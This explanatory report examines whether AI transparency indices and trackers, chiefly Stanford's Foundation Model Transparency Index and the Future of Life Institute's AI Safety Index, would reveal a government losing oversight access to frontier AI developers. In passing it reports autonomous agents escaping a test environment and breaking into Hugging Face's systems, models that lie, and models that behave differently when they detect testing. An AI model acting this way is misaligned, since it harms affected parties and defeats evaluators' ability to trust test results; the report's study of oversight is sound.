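# AI transparency indices and trackers as measures of government oversight

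## What trackers count, and what overseeing AI developers requires

An AI transparency index is a published set of scores for several AI companies. Each score combines a company's ratings on a fixed list of questions, called indicators. A tracker is more broadly any maintained public record of companies' policies or of bills in a legislature, with or without scores. The main examples are the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings of company safety policies, AI Lab Watch and several trackers of AI legislation.

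Journalists, investors and policymakers consult AI transparency indices and trackers to find out what AI companies disclose and how carefully they work. Readers concerned with government oversight need to know something narrower, which is whether any published tracker would show that a government had lost its view into the frontier developers (the companies that train models at or near the highest capability then available). This can happen without a scandal or a broken law. For example, a company can stop giving a state laboratory access to its unreleased models without changing anything on its website.

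### Three audiences for one model

A developer can give information about a model to the public, to outside evaluators under contract, and to public authorities. Officials can read whatever a developer publishes, so public disclosure sets a minimum for what a government can know. Government access is valuable for what the public can't get: unreleased models, models without their safety filters, raw test logs, and engineers who have to answer questions. This access can expand or shrink while public disclosure stays the same.

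A developer can publish a long model card (the document that describes a model's abilities, tests and known faults) without giving any public authority access to the model before launch. The government then learns nothing beyond what the public does. Something similar reportedly happened to Britain in September 2026. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, has typically had access to such models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) summarises press reports that it would not get these models early because the White House had asked both companies to hold them back until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to Kelly by the time of publication.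 If the reports are right, Britain lost early access while the United States kept it, so any claim about "government access" should name the government.

In the reverse case, a state laboratory tests a model confidentially, reports the results to officials and publishes nothing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has worked at least partly in this way. In May 2026 its parent institute, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. The announcement doesn't name the models or give the findings.

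The government can withhold even the terms of such testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. An index based on public documents would have little to score here, even if the government itself was well informed.

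Contracted evaluators are another audience for AI companies' disclosures, but some companies' contracts can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026). As of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Anthropic disputed this, saying that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential material but does not seek approval over the full text.

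Evaluators can also have little access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. A tick beside "external evaluation" on a scorecard would not distinguish that visit from a six-month audit or show whether any regulator had received the results.

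### Oversight capacity as a chain

Oversight capacity is a government's ability to obtain information about advanced AI, understand it and act on it. The US road safety agency already does all of this for cars. It crashes them into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and prescribes national standards. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* compares this work to AI testing. For AI, it helps to split the ability into five parts: power to demand information, receipt of it, access to the model, ability to analyse, and ability to act.

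A government's power to demand information from AI developers comes from law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the possible duties on developers into four groups: giving notice before starting a frontier training run, describing their physical and network security, declaring large data centres and any large computing jobs they run for foreign cloud customers, and handing over safety test results. What a duty covers depends on its exact wording. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach triggered no mandatory report, although it was serious enough to prompt calls for better independent oversight. A tracker that only lists laws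 would have shown a reporting duty in force throughout.

A reporting duty informs a government only when a company files and an official reads the filing. The hardest cases are models that a company runs only in-house. Regulators also learn about products on the market from users, researchers, the press and competitors, but they have no such sources for in-house models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that regulators cannot independently determine which of these systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. More generally, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test, evaluate and monitor emerging risks.

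Access to the model comes in grades, which a yes-or-no indicator hides. Goyal and colleagues measured how much the grades matter. They trained small neural networks to play the auditor, and they varied how far into the target model each one could look, how many queries it could use and how large it was. The answer depended on the task:

- To estimate how unequally a classifier treated two groups, more queries and a bigger auditor helped more than deeper access.
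- To catch a developer that passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, deeper access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, the first step into the hidden layers made the crucial difference, while extra queries and size helped modestly.

The first two tasks used small classifiers the researchers built themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models. Still, the second result is the one relevant to oversight, because a regulator most needs a test when it cannot trust the developer's answers. A government that can only send questions to a model and read the replies nominally has access, but may be unable to test the model in that situation.

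Analysis requires staff, money and computers. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research. Stopping publication reduces public disclosure but does not show how much officials still learn in private. Testing models has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real deployment, so a clean result may show only how a model behaves when it is being tested.

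The last requirement is the ability to act, which ranges from imposing a fine or ordering a developer to fix a fault to halting development. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) addresses the extreme end of this range, examining whether major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. Under Barnett's plan, governments would need to know where the large clusters of AI chips are and monitor what runs on them. A regime of reports and legal liability can work with less information, but it also gives less assurance.

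Governments do not always acquire these links in order. CAISI tests models under agreements with the developers, so it relies on their goodwill instead of the power to demand access. This can work well, and it has given CAISI access to unreleased models, but that access can end without any vote or court ruling.

### Lawful erosion

Lawful erosion is the weakening of oversight by legal means: repeal, pre-emption (a higher level of government overriding a lower one's laws), delay, budget cuts or a narrower mandate. It can weaken any link in the chain, and the other links may still look intact.

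| Link | A generic example of lawful erosion |
|---|---|
| Power to demand information | A national law overrides state reporting duties and puts none in their place |
| Receipt of information | A regulator postpones the first filing date by two years |
| Access to the model | A testing agreement expires, and neither side renews it |
| Ability to analyse | A budget keeps the testing laboratory open with half the staff |
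| Ability to act | An amendment lets an agency go on studying models but removes its power to order changes |

A repeal is recorded in the statute book, and a budget cut usually shows up in the public accounts. An expired agreement may leave no public trace, particularly if its terms were secret. Outsiders may therefore be least likely to notice the expiry of an agreement, the loss that matters most for day-to-day knowledge of new models.

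Oversight can also shrink without any change in the law. Governments have mostly tied extra scrutiny to the amount of computing power used to train a model, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes, partly because they often learn what a model can do only after training. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model is exactly at a legal threshold today, an equally capable one could be trained in a year's time with a third of that compute on the low estimate, or a sixtieth on the high one. The new model would escape the extra scrutiny, and there would be no repeal for anyone to record. Strictly, this is drift rather than lawful erosion, unless a legislature knows about it and chooses to leave the threshold alone.

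Most of the pathways in *The Closing Window* are of this technical or geopolitical kind, and Barnett rates several, including continued algorithmic progress, as almost impossible to reverse. Lawful erosion looks milder because a parliament can re-enact laws it has repealed. But somebody has to notice the erosion in time, which is the reason to have a tracker.

### How makers build an index, and when its score means something

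*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its method in five steps: designing the indicators, selecting companies, gathering information about their practices, scoring each company on each indicator, and then engaging the companies to clarify the record. Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a disclosure that does.

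The separate marks then have to become one number. The usual device is a weighted average:

score = 100 × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here x is 1 if the company satisfies an indicator and 0 if it does not, and w is the weight that the makers give that indicator. Changing the weights can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose an index has ten indicators of equal weight. Nine cover documents that a company might publish, and the tenth covers whether a state laboratory tested its latest model before release. A company with five of the documents and the state test scores 60. The next year it publishes two more documents and ends the state testing. Its score rises to 70, even though the government can no longer test its models before release. The score would have fallen only if the index's makers had given the testing indicator more than twice the weight of a document indicator, and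 they would have needed a reason to do so beforehand.

This is a problem of validity. A score is a valid measure of something if it changes when that thing changes and stays the same when it does not. The imaginary index is not a valid measure of oversight, though it may be a good measure of publication. Keeping the two separate is also fair to the people who build these instruments. Wan and colleagues set out to measure how transparent companies are, and did not offer their score as a measure of state oversight.

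The definition's requirement that a measure stay the same also causes problems. For their 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues updated the indicators, included more companies and adjusted how they gathered information, with good reason, because the industry had changed. But new indicators or new ways of finding evidence can change a company's score even when its conduct stays the same, so a reader comparing two editions has to separate changes in method from changes in conduct.

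### Five tests for a tracker

The same tests apply to an index of companies and to a list of bills.

1. What does it measure? The indicators settle this, since a title can promise more than they deliver. Each indicator concerns some audience (the public, contracted evaluators or a public authority) and, if it touches oversight at all, some link in the chain.

2. Where does its evidence come from? It may come from published documents, from questionnaires that companies fill in, from leaks or from official records. If the makers use only what companies publish, they will miss a fact that a company shares with a ministry in confidence. They will miss its disappearance as well.

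3. Who checks it? Companies often get a chance to correct their own entries, which removes some errors and may introduce a bias, because nobody has much incentive to contest a mark that is too generous. On government access the best-placed checker is the authority concerned, and secrecy rules may keep it quiet.

4. How often does it update? Two dates matter here. The evidence cut-off is the date after which an edition takes in no new facts, and the detection delay is the time between a change in the world and its first appearance in the tracker. If an annual index closes its evidence in June and comes out in December, a testing agreement that lapses in July will appear in the December of the following year at the earliest, 17 months late.

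5. Would it register a loss of government access? A thought experiment gives a first answer: hold every published document fixed, take away the government's access, and see whether any mark changes. Some losses may show indirectly. A model card may credit a state laboratory with testing before release, and an alert scorer could spot that the next card lacks the credit. This is weak evidence, though. A company might drop the line for reasons of space, or keep it after the laboratory's access has shrunk from two months to two days.

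## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and, in the latest edition, Berkeley have issued it three times, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. In July 2026 the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still gave the December edition as the latest. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which houses the project.)

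Wan and colleagues define transparency as public access to information, so the index measures public disclosure. But a few of its 100 indicators mention governments or outside testers, and readers could mistake these for evidence about oversight.

The team's reasons for caring about the public date from the first edition, when Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* argued that secrecy hurts businesses that build on a model, academics who study it, policymakers who must regulate it and consumers who want redress for harm. It treated policymakers as readers of public documents, like everyone else. This is reasonable, because a legislator usually has no more access than a journalist, and a country without its own testing laboratory depends heavily on what companies publish. The team wants the index to change companies as well as measure them, which complicates its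 use as a measure.

### From 100 questions to a score

Each indicator is worth one point, and a company's score is the number of points it earns. The indicators fall into three domains:

- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour.
- 30 "model" indicators cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks, safeguards and release.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use, including who uses it, what the company forbids and how it handles incidents.

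Weighting the indicators equally still gives more weight to topics with more indicators. Twenty of the 100 indicators concern training data, nine concern computing power, and one concerns whether the developer coordinates evaluation with governments.

The 2025 edition took a year to make. From January to April, the team rewrote the indicators and sought feedback on them from outside reviewers and an advisory board. In late April, it contacted 23 companies and asked each for a report on its flagship model. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, which sells AI to businesses. They had four weeks to answer all 100 questions and could ask for up to two more weeks.

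The team then chose six companies it thought too important to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) and compiled their reports itself. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part, and they have no score. One company explained that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

For the six companies, the researchers searched company websites, model cards, papers and companies' reports to regulators. They also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the team checked every item by hand. The 2023 edition did not use an agent, and its researchers probably missed a fair amount of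 information that was already public.

Two researchers then independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company had a week to reply to its draft scores, and many of the replies led to long exchanges of emails and meetings. By the end, companies had clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each, and the mean score had risen by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19.

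The team publishes a report on each company that lists each question, the evidence and the score, so outsiders can check the team's work. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for instance, the team awards the point for how the company acquires training data and quotes a passage from the Claude 4 system card as evidence.

The index's makers disclose ties to some of the companies they score. The Stanford centre has partnerships with Google and with IBM, which ranked first in the index. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Wan and colleagues state that the partnerships did not affect the results.

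### The scores

| Company | Who prepared the 2025 report | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Company | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Company | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Company | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Index team | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Company | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Company | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Company | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Index team | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | Company | 54 | 60 | 31 |
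| Alibaba | Index team | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Index team | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Index team | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | Index team | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |

The top three companies sell mainly to businesses, and none is a frontier developer. Without them, the 2025 average drops to just under 30. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the total cost of their models, with IBM putting one of its Granite models at about $10 million. Wan and colleagues also find that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it.

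Public information about safety was patchy. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Seven disclosed the thresholds at which they would consider a risk unacceptable. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which makes it hard to know how much a good test result means.

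Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit for frontier AI safety. They ranked fourth to seventh and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from standing out. They also considered whether the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures but know of no evidence that it does. The incentive explanation is plausible, but it rests on five companies in a single year, and Meta fits it badly. Anthropic and OpenAI scored the same on 85 of the 100 indicators, whereas Meta matched each of the other members on fewer than 70.

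### How much of the fall is real

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI announced the edition under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average score fell by 17 points from 2024, mostly because the list of companies changed. Five of the 14 companies scored in 2024 dropped out, and four new companies, which averaged 21.5, were added. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and about 49 in 2025, a fall of six points.

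Even that six-point difference isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the team changed most of the indicators. Nine stayed the same, 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 are new. Many changes made the scoring stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. To get credit for a reproducible test, it has to release the code and the prompts. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

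The way the index collected information also changed twice. In 2023 the team scored companies on what it could find in public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and in doing so they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the rise from 37 to 58 therefore came from asking companies for information. In 2025 some companies wrote their own reports, but the team compiled those for Anthropic and Mistral, which had both prepared their own in 2024. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by five, and the totals don't show how much of either drop came from the change in who wrote the report.

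There were real withdrawals too. Wan and colleagues compared the companies' answers on matching indicators, which is the cleanest evidence in the whole series:

- AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it gave neither figure and pointed to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data.
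- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. Its account of how it enforces its usage policies also shrank, from a full description in the GPT-4 system card to a much sparser one in the card for o3.
- Meta gave the type of chip it had used but no longer the number. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and no list of forbidden behaviours like the one it had written for Llama 2.

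The loss of AI21's compute figure is the most relevant of these to oversight, since governments have mostly tied extra scrutiny to training compute. But AI21 is a small developer, and the largest developers had disclosed little about compute to begin with.

A company can also disclose less detail without losing a point. AI21 once reported using 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. For its newer model, it reported "about 1,500 processors" in a rough 60:40 split, and its score stayed the same.

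### What effort does to a score

In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. A company can publish facts that no outsider could have found, such as an organisation chart. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own report earned the point.

Some of the gap is due to selection, because companies that agree to take part are probably more open anyway. Wan and colleagues offer a rough check using six indicators that the team could score without a company's help, because they depend on public information such as open model weights, a change log or terms of use. On these, the companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5, a much smaller gap than in the total scores. With only 13 companies and six indicators, this proves little, but it suggests that both openness and effort matter.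 IBM made the effort, since nearly all its answers follow the format of the samples the team had sent out.

As a way to get companies to disclose more, the index has succeeded. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier count of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures, some because the index team had asked.

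The index is an awkward measure because a company can gain ten points by giving an employee time to answer the index team's emails, and lose them when that employee leaves. Companies are also becoming less willing to take part, according to Stanford CRFM. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted submitted a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

### Where governments come in

Six indicators concern governments or outside testers, which might include a government. For two of them, Wan and colleagues name the companies that earned the point. For the other four, readers can work out only some companies' results from the published scores for groups of indicators. The remaining results are in each company's report.

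| Indicator | What the company has to show | Earned the point | Did not earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-deployment coordination with government | That it coordinates evaluation with government bodies | IBM | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |
| Government commitments | Commitments it has made to government bodies | Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI | Meta, Midjourney, xAI |
| Government use | The five largest government contracts for the model | Not settled by group scores | Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, xAI |
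| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Which outside bodies evaluated the model before release | IBM, Writer | The other 11 |
| External risk evaluation | Which parties it contracted to evaluate risks | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI | The other 8 |
| Specialized access | Whether it grants special access, and roughly how many users in academia, industry, non-profits and governments have it | Amazon, IBM | The other 11 |

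Writer earned the point in the fourth row, for disclosing who had evaluated its model before release. Anthropic and OpenAI did not, even though both had signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's forerunner, in August 2024.

The index has five indicators on risks. Only nine companies scored on any of them, and nine earned the point for listing the risks they had considered, so every company that scored has that point. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored three. Wan and colleagues name both among the companies that published risk tests and among those that named their contracted evaluators, which accounts for their other two points, so neither earned the point for pre-deployment evaluation. Writer scored two, and its second point can only be the one for pre-deployment evaluation.

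The mark presumably depended on how completely a company documented its outside tests. A policymaker who used this column to guess which developers' models government laboratories could examine before release would have picked the wrong companies.

The coordination indicator comes closest to measuring oversight. IBM earned the point, since it earned all seven in the indicator's group, and four companies missed it because they earned none of the seven. Anthropic and OpenAI must have the same score on it, since their results in the group differ only on whether they describe a bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws. Even a full list of the companies that earned the point would be hard to interpret, because the companies supply the evidence and the procedure has no step at which a government confirms that it received anything.

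A score of zero is also hard to interpret. Alibaba and DeepSeek score zero for coordination, but the Chinese state could still know a great deal about both companies. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese companies may work with their own government in other ways that allow for oversight.

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (counting xAI, which signed only part of it) score 11.2 points higher on average than the rest. Wan and colleagues doubt that the code contributed to this gap, because it came out while the scoring was under way. They also note that the AI Act, the law behind the code, requires little disclosure to the public. A developer's score does not change, however much information it gives the EU's AI Office in confidence.

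The indicator for government use covers the government as a customer rather than as a tester. A ministry that buys a chatbot learns what it costs and whether it works, but may learn very little about what the model can do without its safeguards. A state testing laboratory needs to know what the model can do without them, and may buy nothing. Sales to government can grow in the same year that government testing ends, and a company that published its contracts would gain a point for doing so. Adding up every indicator with "government" in its name would therefore mix sales with testing, which can move in opposite directions.

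### If a developer stopped working with state testers

Suppose a developer holds all six points and then stops all cooperation with state testers, giving them no early access to its next model and no answers to their questions. How many of its 100 points could change?

Of the six points, only the one for coordinating evaluation with government is directly at risk. The point for government use is safe because the contracts are unaffected. The other four depend on what else the developer can disclose. It keeps the point for external risk evaluation if it still names its private contractors, and the point for pre-deployment evaluation if it can name another outside body that had access to the model before release. It can also still list any commitments to governments on subjects other than testing, such as security or labelling. For specialized access, it can report that no government users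 have access, because a count of zero still qualifies.

It could therefore lose at most five points, and only if the state testers were its sole outside evaluators and it stopped disclosing anything else. A large developer with private evaluators under contract would more likely lose one point.

It might not lose even that, because the index rewards disclosure, and disclosing that something doesn't happen can count. In the 2024 edition, several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, and this was one of the main areas of new disclosure behind that year's higher scores. In 2025 the team gave points to developers that lacked certain information if they named the party that had it, and generally also to developers that explained that a contract prevented disclosure. By the same logic, a developer that announced it had ended its testing agreement in March would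 have given a full and honest answer. A strict scorer might still refuse the point on the coordination question, which is about conduct, but a frank statement might be enough for the other questions, which are mostly about what the company has disclosed.

A company that submits no report could also keep getting credit for a partnership with a state laboratory after the partnership has ended. The scorers rely on public information for such companies, and a web page about the partnership may be out of date.

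A one-point loss would be too small to notice in a company's total score. In 2025, companies gained nearly ten points on average by replying to their draft scores, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about 11 marks per company.

A reader could detect the change only by comparing the evidence behind a single indicator from one edition to the next, not from the total score. The team introduced the indicators for coordination and commitments in 2025, so the first comparison will be possible when the next edition comes out, if the team keeps their wording.

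## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Twice a year it grades leading AI companies on how safely they develop and deploy their models. The institute compiles a file on each company and asks a panel of outside experts to assign letter grades based on the files, whereas Stanford's index awards points for disclosures. The files are more useful than the grades for studying government oversight, because they record which government laboratories tested a model before release and what each company has promised to tell the authorities.

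The Future of Life Institute published the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth, in July. Earlier editions came out in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. In late August 2026, the web page for the winter edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), still gave July 2026 as the date of the latest edition.

### From evidence to grades

The institute chose nine companies by their models' places on Arena, a public leaderboard, by their continuing investment in frontier models and by region, since it wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It assesses them on 37 indicators in six domains:

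- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders and bug bounties.
- Current Harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers companies' published policies on severe risks.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers company structure and whistleblowing.
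- Information Sharing (10) covers technical specifications, voluntary codes, incident reporting and lobbying.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents and news reports. They also sent each company a survey on 20 April. The survey had 35 questions according to the report, but the parts listed in the report's table of contents add up to 34: sixteen on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on models in internal use and nine on general safety practices. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

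Seven reviewers then read the evidence. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Robert Trager of Oxford's AI governance programme and Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. Each reviewer graded whole domains within their expertise, giving every company one letter per domain from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). They did not mark the indicators separately, and the institute set no weights within a domain. The calculation is simple:

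domain score = average of the reviewers' grades for that domain

overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) / 6

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. The institute keeps panelists' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed on a C+ or split between A and D.

| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade | Answered the 2026 survey |
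|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C (C+ in the text) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | No |

The institute lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in the scorecard but as a C+ in the text on the same page. The C is consistent with the rest of the scorecard, which rounds scores down to the next letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ even though it is closer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI's drop from C+ to C since December therefore reflects a fall of 0.03 points.

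Of the eight companies in both editions, all but Meta scored lower in the later one. The editions are easier to compare than those of Stanford's index because the institute kept 35 indicators and nearly the same panel. However, it added two indicators to Current Harms, on serious incidents and military use, and Trager joined the panel.

### The weakened pause pledges

According to the institute's panel, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause development or deployment unilaterally if a model approached a stated danger threshold. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. The panel judged that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta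 had also backtracked.

Judging by the domain grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. These grades contrast with one reviewer's view that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

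The reviewers had reasons for this, as they considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed of all, and Meta had published a fuller one than before. Still, anyone who followed only the grades would have concluded that both frameworks had improved, even though the panel criticised both in the same edition for going back on a central promise. Extra documents could similarly hide a state laboratory's loss of access.

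### What companies promise to tell governments

The Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications indicator covers more than what governments receive. The institute looks for public commitments to share critical information with governments, other companies or the public, and for a record of what the company has already shared. The information can concern large-scale misuse, near misses, scheming by a model, or a newly discovered capability with severe implications for national security.

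On notifying governments, the grading sheets contain the following:

- Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's transparency law and the EU's AI Act. It covers how staff identify an event, decide whether it is serious enough to report, assemble a response team and report to the authorities by the legal deadline.
- OpenAI has no policy. It answered in the survey that it has no written requirement to notify any external body.
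- Google DeepMind aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if it judges that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".
- Meta undertakes to assess the risk of catastrophe from its internal use of frontier models and to give the authorities a summary "as appropriate".
- For xAI and Mistral, the institute found nothing.
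- Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have identical entries, which describe Chinese law and not the companies. The law makes providers report unlawful AI-generated content and misuse by users. The institute notes that it is not directly tied to catastrophic risks.

OpenAI's answer is the starkest, and the institute recommends that the company commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. California law still requires OpenAI to report critical safety incidents. The company has also signed the EU's code of practice, whose signatories agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. The answer therefore presumably describes OpenAI's internal rules. When an incident triggers no mandatory report, as with the break-in at Hugging Face, a government depends on the company's own policy, and OpenAI had none when it answered the survey.

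The blank entries for xAI and Mistral are probably too harsh. Elsewhere in the same domain, the institute records that Mistral signed the EU code and that xAI signed its safety and security chapter, which contains the commitment to report incidents. Reviewers who read only the notification sheet would have missed this.

Anthropic's entry looks the strongest, but its promise to report by the legal deadline depends on the laws that set the deadline. If California repealed its reporting duty, this part of the framework could lose its force there even if Anthropic didn't change the text.

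Google DeepMind's wording lets the company judge whether a model has reached the critical level, whether the risk is unmitigated and material, and whether telling a government would make AI safer. Of the four Western companies' entries, only Meta's promise specifically addresses in-house use, where regulators have the fewest other sources of information. But the phrase "as appropriate" lets Meta decide when to send anything.

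None of the nine entries lists an incident that a company reported to a government, even though the definition covers track records as well as promises. The track records in the sheets are mostly public. Since February 2024, OpenAI has published nine accounts of how it disrupted misuse of its models, and Anthropic published three in 2025. The sheets also list an agreement by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. In February 2026 the Forum confirmed that its members had shared such information, but it did not name the companies or the kinds of incident. A company could impress a reviewer with public reports and exchanges with competitors without ever sending a government a confidential report.

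The entries for the Chinese companies have a different flaw. They show what the Chinese state can demand about unlawful content, but not whether the companies comply or what else officials learn. The institute notes that Z.ai's rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment. The company ratings in these entries partly measure a government's rules.

### Which state laboratories tested the models

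The indicator for external testing before release, part of the Risk Assessment domain, measures whether independent experts had meaningful access to a model. The institute looks at who the testers were, how deep their access was, how long it lasted, who paid, and whether they could choose their methods and publish their findings. In this edition, the survey also covered each tester's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company.

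| Company and model | State laboratories in its entry | Other testers in its entry |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, CAISI | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, individual red-teamers; METR (not directly for this model) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta, Muse Spark | None | Apollo Research, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design, HandshakeAI, Irregular, Scale AI, SecureBio |
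| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | None; the company confirmed that it commissioned no such testing |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | None | None |

The institute's files are more useful on this point than Stanford's 2025 scores because they show that Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with UK AISI and that OpenAI also worked with CAISI.

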